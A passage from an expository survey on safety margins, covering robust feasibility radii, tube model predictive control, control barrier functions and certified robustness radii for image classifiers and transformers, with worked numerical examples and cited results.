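The plan that reaches the radius may be useless. In the factory example, suppose that only the numbers 10, 3 and 4 in the material constraint are uncertain. The plan that tolerates the largest error is to make nothing, which satisfies the constraint under any change of length up to 10. *A unified approach to inverse robust optimization problems* (2021) criticizes the radius for not indicating how much worse the objective becomes, and also calls the fixed shape of the uncertainty set rather restrictive.

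One solution is to require a minimum level of performance. Liers, Schewe and Thürauf describe this method in *Radius of Robust Feasibility for Mixed-Integer Problems*, drawing on earlier work on choosing sites for facilities, where the planner sets a budget and then looks for the most robust plan within it. If the factory must earn a profit of at least 2, the most robust plan is (1.5, 0.5). It has a material margin of 3.5 and survives changes in the data of length up to 3.5/√(1.5² + 0.5² + 1), or about 1.87. The plan (1, 1) earns the same profit but survives changes only up to 1.73.

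This calculation treats the profit target and the constraints x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 as exact. Liers and colleagues call such constraints "safe" and extend the definition of the radius to cover them, because in most real problems only some of the data are uncertain. The radius can then be infinite, for example if some plan is feasible whatever the uncertain numbers are.

Liers and colleagues also correct a problem with units. The constraints x + 1 ≥ 0 and 2x + 2 ≥ 0 allow the same plans. But if every number can be off by up to α, the first has a radius of 1 and the second a radius of 2, because the same absolute error is a smaller proportion of the larger numbers. They therefore scale the errors in each constraint by the smallest absolute value among its nonzero coefficients, so that multiplying a constraint by a positive number no longer changes the radius.

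### Distance to ill-posedness

The radius assumes that the planner commits to a plan beforehand. A related measure, the distance to ill-posedness, is the size of the smallest change in the data that can bring a solvable system to the edge of having no solution. Data on this edge are ill-posed because an arbitrarily small change can leave no plan. For example, the pair x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0 has a distance of zero. Goberna and colleagues trace the measure to work that James Renegar published in 1994.

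The distance can never be smaller than the radius, because a plan that works for all data within α shows that each version within α is solvable. For ordinary linear inequalities whose numbers can all change separately, Goberna and colleagues show that the two are equal if the size of a change is the largest straight-line length of the change in any one constraint. In their example, errors of length 1/√2 can turn the constraints into

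0.5x − 0.5 ≥ 0 and 1.5 − 1.5x ≥ 0.

The only plan left is x = 1, and any larger errors in the same direction would rule it out too. Waiting to see the data before choosing therefore gives no larger guarantee than committing to x = 1 beforehand.

The bakery is different because demand affects both constraints. With an expected demand of 150, a plan to bake 175 loaves works for any demand from 125 to 175. No fixed plan tolerates a larger deviation in both directions, so the radius is 25. But if the bakery can wait until it knows the demand before deciding how much to bake, it always has a plan that works, so a change in demand alone cannot make its problem unsolvable.

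For some problems with more complicated constraints, such as limits on the length of a vector, Goberna and colleagues prove only that the distance is at least the radius and at most a certain multiple of it. They describe extending the radius to plans that adjust afterwards as a major challenge. Liers and colleagues give a practical example from the European gas market. A network operator has to announce how much gas customers may put in and take out at each point, and must then be able to transport any combination within those limits. It can choose how to run the network after seeing the combination, so each combination can have its own plan. When Liers and colleagues wrote, nobody had solved this problem in general.

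### Whole-number plans

Some plans must consist of whole numbers, such as plans for how many trucks to send or which factories to open. A strictly feasible plan still meets its requirements after small changes in the data, because the plan itself doesn't have to change. But the planner can no longer move a fraction of the way towards a safer plan, and the radius of changes that leave some acceptable plan may be smaller.

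Liers and colleagues illustrate this with the constraints 2x − 1.5 ≥ 0 and 3.5 − 2x ≥ 0, which allow x to be between 0.75 and 1.75. Every number can be off by up to α, so each margin can shrink by up to α(x + 1) when x is positive. If fractions are allowed, the best choice is x = 1.25, where both margins are 1 and the radius is 1/2.25 = 4/9, or about 0.44. The only whole number in the range is 1, where the smaller margin is 0.5 and the radius is 0.25.

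The whole-number radius can never exceed the fractional radius, because every whole-number plan is also available when fractions are allowed. Liers and colleagues prove that the two are equal if all the data are uncertain and each value below the fractional radius has a plan that works, but the radius itself has none. For example, if the coefficient 1 and the constant 2 in 1x − 2 ≥ 0 can each be off by up to α, a robust plan needs x to be at least (2 + α)/(1 − α). This is 29 at α = 0.9 and 299 at α = 0.99, but at α = 1 no plan works. As α approaches 1, the robust plans grow without limit. In general, such plans can gain more and more room to spare, and rounding them to whole numbers uses up only a limited amount of it, so a robust whole-number plan exists for every α below the radius.

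This result can fail when some data are exact. In another of their examples, one variable can grow without limit, but a second must be a whole number within a narrow range. The radius is 0.2, compared with 1 if the second variable could take fractional values.

Whole numbers also make the radius harder to compute. Liers and colleagues tested several methods on problems from MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection of whole-number and mixed problems. According to Goberna and colleagues, every version of the main algorithm failed to solve the same 13 test problems within two hours.

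## Does a margin last when disturbances keep arriving?

A margin large enough for any single disturbance may run out after many small ones. Whether it does depends on what happens to each deviation before the next disturbance arrives. If the wind pushes a ship off course on Monday, the ship is still off course when the wind pushes it again on Tuesday. A bakery that misjudges Monday's demand doesn't carry the error over, because it starts Tuesday with a fresh batch.

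### How small disturbances add up

Let x(k) be a system's deviation from its plan after k steps, and suppose that

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + w(k),

where w(k) is a new disturbance of size at most 0.1. Old deviations fade if a is between 0 and 1, persist if a is 1, and grow if a is above 1. The system starts at x(0) = 0 and has to stay within 0.5 of its plan. Its two constraints, 0.5 − x ≥ 0 and 0.5 + x ≥ 0, therefore both start with a margin of 0.5, five times the largest disturbance.

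In the worst case, every disturbance has its full size and the same sign. The deviation then grows as follows.

| Step | a = 0.8 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 5.73 |

With a = 1.1 the system can break its limit at step 5, and with a = 1 at step 6. With a = 0.8 it never does. To see why, write the deviation as a sum of everything that has happened so far:

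x(k) = aᵏx(0) + aᵏ⁻¹w(0) + … + a·w(k−2) + w(k−1).

If the system starts at zero and no disturbance exceeds w̄, the deviation after k steps is at most w̄(1 + |a| + |a|² + … + |a|ᵏ⁻¹). When |a| is below 1, this bound stays below w̄/(1 − |a|), which is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 in the first column. When |a| is 1 or more, the bound grows without limit, so the worst-case deviation eventually exceeds any finite margin. Gain and phase margins help show whether deviations die away, but not how large they become under steady disturbance.

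Random disturbances partly cancel, but when a is 1, this only delays the problem. If the disturbances are independent and spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the standard deviation of x(k) is about 0.058√k, which reaches 0.5 after 75 steps.

In continuous time, suppose that a system's velocity depends on its state with Lipschitz constant L, and that disturbances change the velocity by at most d. The gap r between the disturbed and undisturbed paths then grows at a rate of at most Lr + d. Grönwall's inequality turns this limit on the rate into a limit on the gap itself:

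r(t) ≤ (d/L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

A margin that covers a distance m therefore lasts for at least (1/L)·ln(1 + Lm/d). If L is 1 per second, d is 0.1 per second and m is 0.5, the margin lasts at least 1.8 seconds. Doubling m to 1 raises this minimum to only 2.4 seconds, because by then the gap is growing exponentially.

Grönwall's bound grows even for a stable system, because a Lipschitz constant limits how fast the gap between two paths can change but not whether it grows or shrinks. The velocities x and −x both have L = 1, although the first drives two paths apart and the second pulls them together. A contracting system pulls any two paths together at a rate of at least λ times their distance, so under disturbances the gap r grows at a rate of at most −λr + d and never exceeds d/λ. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra, 2026) uses this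 property to build margins that last under any bounded disturbance.

### Regions that a controller can hold

Feedback can turn a system that amplifies deviations into one that shrinks them. Add a control u to the third column of the table:

x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k) + w(k).

If the controller always sets u = −0.3x, the system behaves as if a were 0.8, and the deviation stays within 0.5. At x = 0.5, the control has size 0.15.

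The interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is then a robust invariant set. In *Robust Constraint Satisfaction for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems*, Bürger and Guay (2008) call a set robust invariant if some feedback law keeps the system inside it forever, from any starting state in the set and under every allowed disturbance.

If the actuator can supply only 0.12, full control and the worst disturbance at x = 0.2 give 0.22 − 0.12 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the controller can just keep the state where it is. Beyond 0.2, the worst disturbance moves the state farther out even under full control. At x = 0.3 the margin is 0.2, twice the largest disturbance, but repeated worst-case disturbances still carry the system past 0.5 at the twelfth step, even with full opposing control throughout. The largest invariant set runs only from −0.2 to 0.2, and the margin that lasts is the distance to the edge of that set.

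A margin can run out even without a disturbance. In *Using Dynamic Safety Margins as Control Barrier Functions*, Freire and Nicotra (2024) study a system with velocity (x² − 1)x + u, where the control u is limited to about 0.77 and x must stay between −2 and 2. Once x passes about 1.27, the system drifts outwards faster than the control can push it back. Freire and Nicotra point out that x will then cross the limit wherever it is set. Moving the limit from 2 to 20 would only delay the crossing.

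In continuous time, a test based on a theorem by Nagumo can show that a set is invariant without checking every possible path. A path can leave the set only by crossing its boundary, so it is enough to check the boundary. At each boundary point, some permitted control must keep the velocity from pointing outwards, whatever the disturbance.

Because a boundary still has infinitely many points, Varnell, Mukhopadhyay and Zhang (2016), in *Discretized Boundary Methods for Computing Smallest Forward Invariant Sets*, build it from flat faces and test finitely many points on each. If the velocity at a test point has an inward component of at least ε under every disturbance, and the velocities have Lipschitz constant ℓ, then no velocity points outwards within a distance ε/ℓ of that point on the same face. This applies the basic theorem with inward speed as the margin. If every test point passes and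 these neighbourhoods together cover every face, the system can never leave the set.

### Tube model predictive control

Many controllers also have to move the system to a target. In model predictive control, a computer plans the next several steps, applies only the first control in the plan, measures the result and plans again. If the plan runs along a constraint, the next disturbance can push the system past it.

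Tube model predictive control prevents this by using two versions of the system. The nominal version has state z, control v and no disturbances. The real version has state x, which deviates from the nominal state by e = x − z. For the system with a = 1.1, suppose the state limit is 0.5 and the control limit is 0.2.

1. Choose a feedback that pulls the real system towards the nominal one. With u = v − 0.6e, the deviation obeys e(k+1) = 0.5e(k) + w(k).
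2. Bound the deviation. It never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, so the real state stays in a tube of radius 0.2 around the nominal path.
3. Tighten the constraints by the width of the tube. The nominal state has to stay within 0.3. The feedback may need 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 of the control, which leaves 0.08 for the plan.
4. Plan a nominal path within these tighter limits, apply its first control plus the feedback, and repeat.

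The real state is then at most 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 and the real control at most 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.2. *Tube-Based Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2026) proves in general that if the plan meets the tightened limits, the real state and control meet the original limits at every step. With feedback of −0.3e instead of −0.6e, the tube would have a radius of 0.5 and leave no room for the nominal state to move.

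The guarantee is useful only if the planner can keep finding a path. Recursive feasibility means that if the planning problem has a solution once, it will have one at every later step. To ensure this, the planner requires every nominal path to end in a terminal set, a region where some simple control rule can keep the nominal state within the tightened limits forever. In the example, the whole interval from −0.3 to 0.3 can serve as the terminal set, because the rule v = −0.2z shrinks the nominal state by a tenth per step and never needs an input larger than 0.06 in magnitude.

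The proof builds each new plan from the previous one by dropping the first step, which has already happened, keeping the rest, and adding a final step using the rule for the terminal set. The remaining steps still meet the tightened limits because they met them in the old plan. The added step meets them because the old plan ended in the terminal set. The real state may differ from the old plan's prediction, but it is still in the tube, so the new plan can start from the predicted nominal state. The planner may find a better plan, but this one is always available, so by induction the planner has a valid plan at every step.

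*Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) gives a proof in the same stages for chaotic systems, in which tiny deviations grow quickly. Its theorem guarantees that the actuators will stay within their limit only if a calculated bound on the control is no larger than that limit. Otherwise, engineers have to check on the running system whether the actuators stay within the limit.

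The planner can instead restart each plan from the measured state. The deviation is then zero at the start of the plan and can grow along it, so later steps need more tightening. Fici, Wahby and colleagues (2026), in *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, use this version in simulations of a two-wheeled robot that has to balance upright. Their controller acts every 0.01 seconds and plans 20 steps ahead. It can apply up to 2.2 volts in either direction and allows for a disturbance of up to 0.075 volts. If δ(i) is the allowance for deviations i steps ahead, then δ(0) = 0 and

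δ(i+1) = 0.815δ(i) + δ(1).

The allowance at the end of the plan is about 5.3 times δ(1), the effect of one disturbance. When the robot plans again, the step that was i + 1 steps ahead is now i steps ahead, so its allowance falls by 0.815ⁱδ(1). One new disturbance has also arrived, but at most 0.815ⁱδ(1) of its effect remains after i more steps, so the room the plan gains is exactly enough to absorb it.

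This calculation holds only if deviations shrink to 0.815 of their size at every step. Fici and colleagues' matrix condition guarantees only a factor of about 0.90, the square root of 0.815, and the final allowance would then have to be about 9 times δ(1). They also let the planner exceed the state limits, with a large penalty for doing so. The planner therefore always finds a solution, but that solution may not keep the robot within its limits.

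A fixed tube reserves room for the worst disturbance even when conditions are calm. Dey and Bhasin (2026), in *Adaptive Tube MPC*, narrow the tube as the controller learns more about the system, and prove that the plans stay feasible. *Safe Navigation with Zonotopic Tubes* (2025) recalculates the tube and the feedback together, so the controller can start from more states than with a fixed tube. Its proof assumes that this recalculation has a solution. In *Real-Time Control of Sustainable Data Centers* (2026), a data centre's battery corrects for forecast errors, and the controller re-estimates the range of disturbances at every step so that it holds back less battery power when uncertainty is low.

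### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function needs no plan. It uses only the current margin and how fast that margin is changing. Let h(x) ≥ 0 be the constraint. The controller has to choose a control that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive number α. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. A system that starts with a margin h(0) still has at least h(0)e^(−αt) after a time t, so it never reaches the limit. For h to count as a barrier function, a permitted control that meets the condition has to exist at every safe state.

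Engineers often build this condition into a safety filter, which takes each command from another controller and replaces it with the closest command that satisfies the condition. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes such a filter for laboratories where an AI system runs the experiments.

Now let a disturbance of size at most d act on the system, and let L be the most by which one unit of disturbance can change dh/dt. The filter doesn't know the disturbance, so it can guarantee only

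dh/dt ≥ −αh − Ld.

Define y = h + Ld/α. Since Ld/α is constant, y changes at the same rate as h, and the right-hand side equals −αy. So dy/dt ≥ −αy, which means that y(t) ≥ y(0)e^(−αt). In terms of h,

h(t) ≥ −Ld/α + (h(0) + Ld/α)e^(−αt).

If h starts at zero or above, it therefore always stays above −Ld/α, so the constraint may fail, but by less than the known amount Ld/α. Applying the filter to h − b instead of h, with a back-off of b = Ld/α, prevents any failure, because h − b never falls below −b and so h never falls below zero.

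Suppose that h is a robot's distance from a wall and that a slippery floor can add up to 0.1 metres per second to its approach speed. L is 1, so the back-off is 20 centimetres with α = 0.5 per second and 5 centimetres with α = 2. But the larger α also lets the robot approach faster, so it needs stronger brakes. If we ignore the back-off, a robot one metre from the wall may approach at 2 metres per second instead of 0.5. To keep meeting the condition at that speed, it has to brake at 4 metres per second squared instead of 0.25.

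Input-to-state safety is the general name for a guarantee that h stays above a negative level that depends on the size of the disturbance. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) stresses that such a guarantee generally protects only an enlarged set, not the original safe set. Freire and colleagues contrast it with robust barrier functions, which counter the worst disturbance at every moment. Input-to-state safety is usually less cautious, but the small violations it allows may be unacceptable where safety is critical. In the calculation above, the back-off turns input-to-state safety into the robust kind, because applying the filter to h − b requires an extra αb = Ld of inward motion, which equals the most the disturbance can take away.

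The robot's controller could set its speed directly, but many controllers can't. A car going too fast to stop will hit the wall even though its distance to the wall is still positive. Bürger and Guay handle this by adding constraints one at a time, so that enforcing each one keeps the previous one satisfied. Their example is a rotor suspended between two electromagnets that it must not touch. The voltage changes the magnetic flux, which changes the rotor's acceleration, then its speed and finally its position. In the sign convention used here, the first constraint is that the gap to the magnet is at least zero. The second is that the speed of approach is at most a constant times the gap. The third limits the magnetic force and includes a back-off for the largest disturbing force. The voltage affects this third constraint directly, so the controller enforces it, which keeps the gap from falling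 below zero.

### When the actuators are weak

A common shortcut is to use the original constraint as the barrier function and tune α until the controller works in simulation. Freire and Nicotra tested this on the system with limits at −2 and 2, using values of α from 0.07 to 7. The system started at 0.51 with a target of 1.5, which is beyond the point of no return at 1.27. With larger values of α, the system followed its target more closely but sooner reached a state where no permitted control satisfied the filter. With enough tuning, the controller worked for the first 10 seconds, but nothing guaranteed that it would keep working after that.

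Their own method starts with a controller known to stabilize the system at a chosen target. It measures how close the system would come to a violation if that controller took over, and uses this as the barrier function. The filter can change the target as well as the control. It always has a permitted choice, because it can leave the target unchanged and let the stabilizing controller act. Freire and colleagues extend this method to bounded disturbances.

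In *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026) adjust the margin to what the actuators can deliver. Let q be the size of the change in dh/dt per unit of control. They consider disturbances of size at most δ that add to the control, which can lower dh/dt by up to qδ. The filter raises the required dh/dt by q²/ε, where ε is a tuning parameter. For any q, q²/ε − qδ is at least −εδ²/4, so with a constant ε and the simple condition above, h stays above −εδ²/(4α). A smaller ε reduces the possible violation but requires more from the actuators.

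Li and colleagues work out how small ε can be. At each state, they calculate by how much the strongest permitted control exceeds the ordinary barrier condition. This surplus must be at least q²/ε, so ε must be at least q² divided by the surplus. If the surplus is negative, no ε will work. They let ε rise with h, so that the filter is strict near the limit and relaxed far from it. They use software to choose the two numbers that define this curve, checking sample states and adding an allowance based on Lipschitz constants for the states in between.

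They tested the method in a simulation of one car following another. The car in front drives at 15 metres per second, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared until it stops. The following car can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared and accelerate at up to 0.8, and a constant disturbance adds 1.2 to its acceleration. With the new method, the following car stayed within its braking and acceleration limits, avoided a collision and kept a shorter gap than with the other three controllers tested. A version with hand-picked parameters sometimes commanded braking or acceleration beyond the car's limits.

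The simulation is better evidence than the certificate. If both cars drive steadily at 15 metres per second and h is zero, the formula requires ε to be at least 0.26, but the published parameters give 0.0056. Either that number is a misprint or the check should have rejected it. One possible cause is that the calculation used a Lipschitz constant of 0.2 for h, although h changes by one metre for every metre of gap. The general argument is also incomplete, because Li and colleagues prove that the filter has a solution only where h ≥ 0, and the disturbance may push h slightly below zero.

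Alan and De Schutter (2025), in *Uniform Feasibility For Smoothed Backup Control Barrier Functions*, certify in advance that a filter will always have a solution. Their example is an object with position x₁ and speed x₂, whose acceleration the controller can set anywhere between −2 and 2. The constraint is x₁ + 2x₂ + 1 ≥ 0. It can't serve as a barrier function on its own, because at x₁ = 9 and x₂ = −5 the margin is zero and keeps falling even at the maximum acceleration.

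The remedy is a backup controller that can bring the object to rest. The filter simulates the backup for the next 2 seconds and records the margin every 0.1 seconds, which gives 21 margins. It also checks that the object ends in a small region that it never leaves under the backup controller. The usual filter limits how fast each margin may fall, but these 21 limits can conflict. Alan and De Schutter started the object at (−2.5, 3) with a main controller that constantly commanded an acceleration of −2, and tried five values of α from 0.01 to 1. For every value below 1, at times no permitted acceleration satisfied all the limits.

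They then replaced the 21 margins with a single smooth approximation to the smallest one:

−(1/θ)·ln(e^(−θb₁) + … + e^(−θb₂₁)).

This smoothed margin never exceeds the true minimum margin and is at most ln(21)/θ below it. They used θ = 1,524, so it understates the true minimum by at most 0.002. They also showed that the backup controller always increases the smoothed margin, so the filter can always use the backup's command. The filter had a solution throughout all five runs. However, their example includes no disturbances, and they verified some of its conditions only at points on a grid.

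### Bounds, sampling and spare capacity

All these guarantees assume a known limit on the disturbance, and persistence magnifies any error in that limit. With a = 0.8, each extra 0.01 in the largest disturbance requires an extra 0.05 of margin. If disturbances have no upper limit, no finite margin is certain to last.

The size of the disturbance can also depend on the controller's commands. Buch, Liao and Seiler (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties*, consider actuators that deliver more or less than the controller commands. If an actuator may deliver anything from 80% to 120% of a command, stronger corrections bring larger possible errors. To guarantee a given correction, the controller has to command 25% more than it needs. Buch and colleagues assume that the actuators are strong enough to carry out these larger commands.

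Controllers also have to act often enough. In the example with a = 1.1, disturbances can add up to as much as 0.61 over five steps, so a controller that measures and corrects only every fifth step can't guarantee a limit of 0.5, no matter how strong it is. If it acts every fourth step, the disturbances add up to at most 0.46 between corrections, and a strong enough controller can keep the system within the limit.

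A margin that is positive at every measurement can still fall below zero in between, just as a robot's path can clip an obstacle between two waypoints. The same buffer works here, with the time between measurements in place of the distance between waypoints. If the margin can change by up to 20 metres per second and is measured every 0.1 seconds, the buffer must be 1 metre. Alan and De Schutter mention that their 0.1-second spacing requires a similar tightening, which they leave out for simplicity.

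Finally, the controller needs spare capacity at the moment a disturbance arrives. *Tilt as a Certified Resource* (Silano and Saska, 2026) describes a drone that is pressing against a wall when a gust hits. The drone may be producing exactly the force it should, with every rotor below its speed limit, and still be unable to respond. Air resistance on a rotor grows with the square of its speed, and at some speed it absorbs all the torque the motor can produce. At 90% of that speed, only 19% of the torque is left to spin the rotor faster.

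Silano and Saska therefore treat the capacity to change the force quickly as a separate margin. They calculate it from the motors alone, set a minimum and enforce that minimum with a control barrier function. On a conventional drone, speeding up some rotors means slowing others to keep the same total force, and near the best operating point this doesn't increase the capacity. Their drone can also recover capacity by tilting its rotors. In simulations of an eight-rotor drone in severe gusts, conventional controllers lost control, and a controller that could tilt the rotors but didn't enforce the minimum let the capacity fall below it. With the minimum enforced, the drone kept enough capacity to respond.

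## Can a neural network be given a proven margin?

The controllers described so far rely on equations that engineers can write down. A neural network's behaviour comes instead from its weights, millions or billions of numbers that a training program adjusts until the network does well on examples. Nobody can tell by looking at the weights which inputs will go wrong. The basic theorem can still apply, because it requires only a margin and a limit on steepness, and a network can have both.

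### From a gap in scores to a certified radius

An image classifier gives every possible class a score and answers with the highest-scoring class. Suppose that a photo scores 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox. The answer remains "cat" as long as

F_cat − F_dog ≥ 0 and F_cat − F_fox ≥ 0.

These constraints on the photo have margins of 2 and 4. The minimum margin is the gap between the top score and the runner-up.

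A large gap gives little protection on its own. For many networks, a change to the image that is too small to see can alter the answer, and researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how to turn the gap into a certified radius, a distance within which no change can alter the answer. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores, with straight-line length for both images and scores. A disturbance of length r then moves the list by at most Lr. The shortest move that closes a gap lowers the top score and raises the runner-up equally. Changing each by a moves the list by √2·a and closes the gap by 2a, so the gap shrinks by at most √2 for each unit that the list moves. A gap of M therefore guarantees a radius of

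M/(√2·L).

With L = 1, the photo's gap of 2 gives a certified radius of 1.41. With L = 10, it gives only 0.14.

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, had a gap of 10.2, but a change to the image of length about 0.07 closed it. Its Lipschitz constant must therefore be at least 10.2/(0.07√2), or about 100. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a gap of only 0.34.

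Hein and Andriushchenko published a guarantee of this kind in 2017. It divides the gap between two scores by the steepest slope of their difference. In 2018 Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama trained networks to make the gap large relative to the Lipschitz constant.

A certified radius shows that an answer is stable, but not that it is right, because the formula does not involve the true class. If the photo shows a fox and the network classifies it as a cat, the certificate guarantees that the network will keep classifying it as a cat under any disturbance within the radius. To certify that an answer is right, the program would need the true class when it runs, and Brau and colleagues write that no current approach comes close to this.

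### Keeping the Lipschitz constant small

A typical layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a simple function to each number in the result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. That function never increases the distance between two inputs, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. If one layer at most doubles a disturbance and the next at most triples it, the two together multiply it by at most 6. Multiplying the constants of all the layers therefore gives an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

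This bound can be far too high, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, while the second halves x₁ and doubles x₂. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. For ten layers alternating in this way, the product is 1,024 and the true constant is still 1. Computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so for large networks researchers usually compute a bound instead.

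The usual solution is to build the network from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Every layer then has a constant of 1, so the product of the constants is also 1. A penalty during training can keep the matrices close to orthogonal, but it doesn't enforce the limit exactly. Another method computes each matrix from freely adjustable numbers, using a formula whose result is always orthogonal, or at least never stretches a vector. A third changes the matrices during training only in ways that keep them orthogonal.

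A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself guarantee a large certified radius. Dividing all the scores by L gives any network a constant of 1 but leaves the radius unchanged, just as measuring the factory's material in smaller units made its plan no safer. Training therefore also has to reward large gaps. A network with a constant of 1 needs a gap of 0.2 to reach a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), which is a common target.

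Software can also miscalculate the constant. A common method for finding the most a matrix can stretch a vector approaches the answer from below, so stopping early underestimates L and overstates the radius. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of one published certifier revealed exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

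### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing doesn't require the network's Lipschitz constant. A program makes many copies of the image and adds random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every colour value in each copy. The network classifies the noisy copies, and the program takes the most common answer. Let p be the probability that the network classifies a noisy copy as "cat". If p is above one half, "cat" is the most common answer.

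Moving the image changes p, but the noise limits how fast. The worst case is a network that answers "cat" on one side of a flat boundary and something else on the other, with the image moving straight towards that boundary. Only the noise in that direction matters, so p = Φ(a), where a is the image's distance to the boundary divided by σ, and Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. Moving the image a distance r lowers a by r/σ. Since a = Φ⁻¹(p), this means Φ⁻¹(p) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ, and the same constant holds for any other network.

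The answer is safe while p is above one half, which is where Φ⁻¹(p) is zero. So Φ⁻¹(p) is the margin, and dividing it by 1/σ gives a certified radius of

σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published this result in 2019. Their general formula also uses the runner-up's probability and reduces to this one when the runner-up gets all the remaining votes.

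The exact value of p is unknown, so the program must use a lower bound estimated from the votes. With 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote shows only that p is at least 0.9993, at 99.9% confidence, which limits the radius to 3.2σ. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) shows such a limit on handwritten digits, where plain smoothing with σ = 0.25 certified 69.0% of the images at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1.0.

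More noise raises the limit but makes the images harder to recognize. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) addresses this by using a second network to remove the noise before a ready-made classifier sees the image. Smoothing still requires a lot of computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) reports a comparison in which it took about 2,000 runs of the network per certified input, whereas a Lipschitz certificate takes one. The smoothing guarantee also covers only the result of the vote, not the original network's answer, and has a small chance of being wrong.

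### How much accuracy does a certificate cost?

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a chosen size. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracies among the Lipschitz-based methods it compares, using networks with up to two billion weights. All radii are straight-line lengths, with each colour value running from 0 to 1.

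| Test set | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% | |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% | |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% | |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 57.0% | 41.2% | | |
| ImageNet, network trained for radius 1 | 41.0% | | | 22.4% |

The networks for the two CIFAR datasets were also trained on artificial images. On ImageNet, the previous best certified accuracy at radius 1 in the comparison was 14.2%.

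These radii are small. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, each stored in steps of 1/255. A radius of 36/255 covers a change of 36 steps in one value, or about two-thirds of a step in every value at once.

The loss of ordinary accuracy is also large on harder tasks. The ready-made classifier in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* gets 88.6% of ImageNet images right, compared with 57.0% for the network certified at 36/255. But larger certified networks do better. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% by making the layers four times as wide.

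An image without a certificate may still be safe. *LiST* explains that true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under the best known attacks. Certified accuracy counts only proven cases, and an attack may miss the worst change. The new figures from Hu and colleagues come from training with low-precision arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues point out that the Lipschitz constant is then only as reliable as that arithmetic.

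### Do language models have a Lipschitz constant?

Most language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers. An attention layer computes a new list for each token as a weighted average over the tokens, and the weights depend on products of the numbers in the tokens' lists. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that the standard form of attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs.

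A stripped-down example shows the problem. Suppose that three tokens have the single values t, c and −c. The layer replaces t with an average of the three, using weights proportional to e^(t²), e^(tc) and e^(−tc). At t = 0 the average is zero, and its slope with respect to t is

(1 + 2c²)/3.

The slope is 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. It grows without limit because changing t changes the weights, which multiply values that can be arbitrarily large.

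Attention does have a Lipschitz constant if the values are bounded, just as x² does on a bounded interval. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues use this in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) to train transformers whose constant stays below a known bound. They cap the size of the weights throughout training, rescale the attention products and remove layer normalization, a standard step that can also amplify small differences without limit.

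A small model with a bound below 2 correctly predicted 60% of the tokens in held-out Shakespeare text. The results were much worse for a model with 145 million weights on ordinary internet text.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 39.4% |
| Tightly constrained | 10 | 21.2% |
| Moderately constrained | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| Loosely constrained | 10^264 | 39.5% |

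Dividing any realistic gap in scores by 10^264 gives a radius of practically zero. The bound is this large because it multiplies together the bounds for each layer, and the true constant may be far smaller. Over 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value was 160 in the loosely constrained model, against 148,480 in the unconstrained one. This suggests that the loosely constrained model operates far from the worst case, but it doesn't provide a smaller bound.

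As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older type common in image recognition. Even a useful bound would be a limit on changes to the lists of numbers that represent tokens, so a guarantee about text would also require working out how far each change of wording moves those lists.

### Certificates for changed words

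Unlike the brightness of a pixel, a word can't be changed by 1%, so researchers often measure changes to text by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another.

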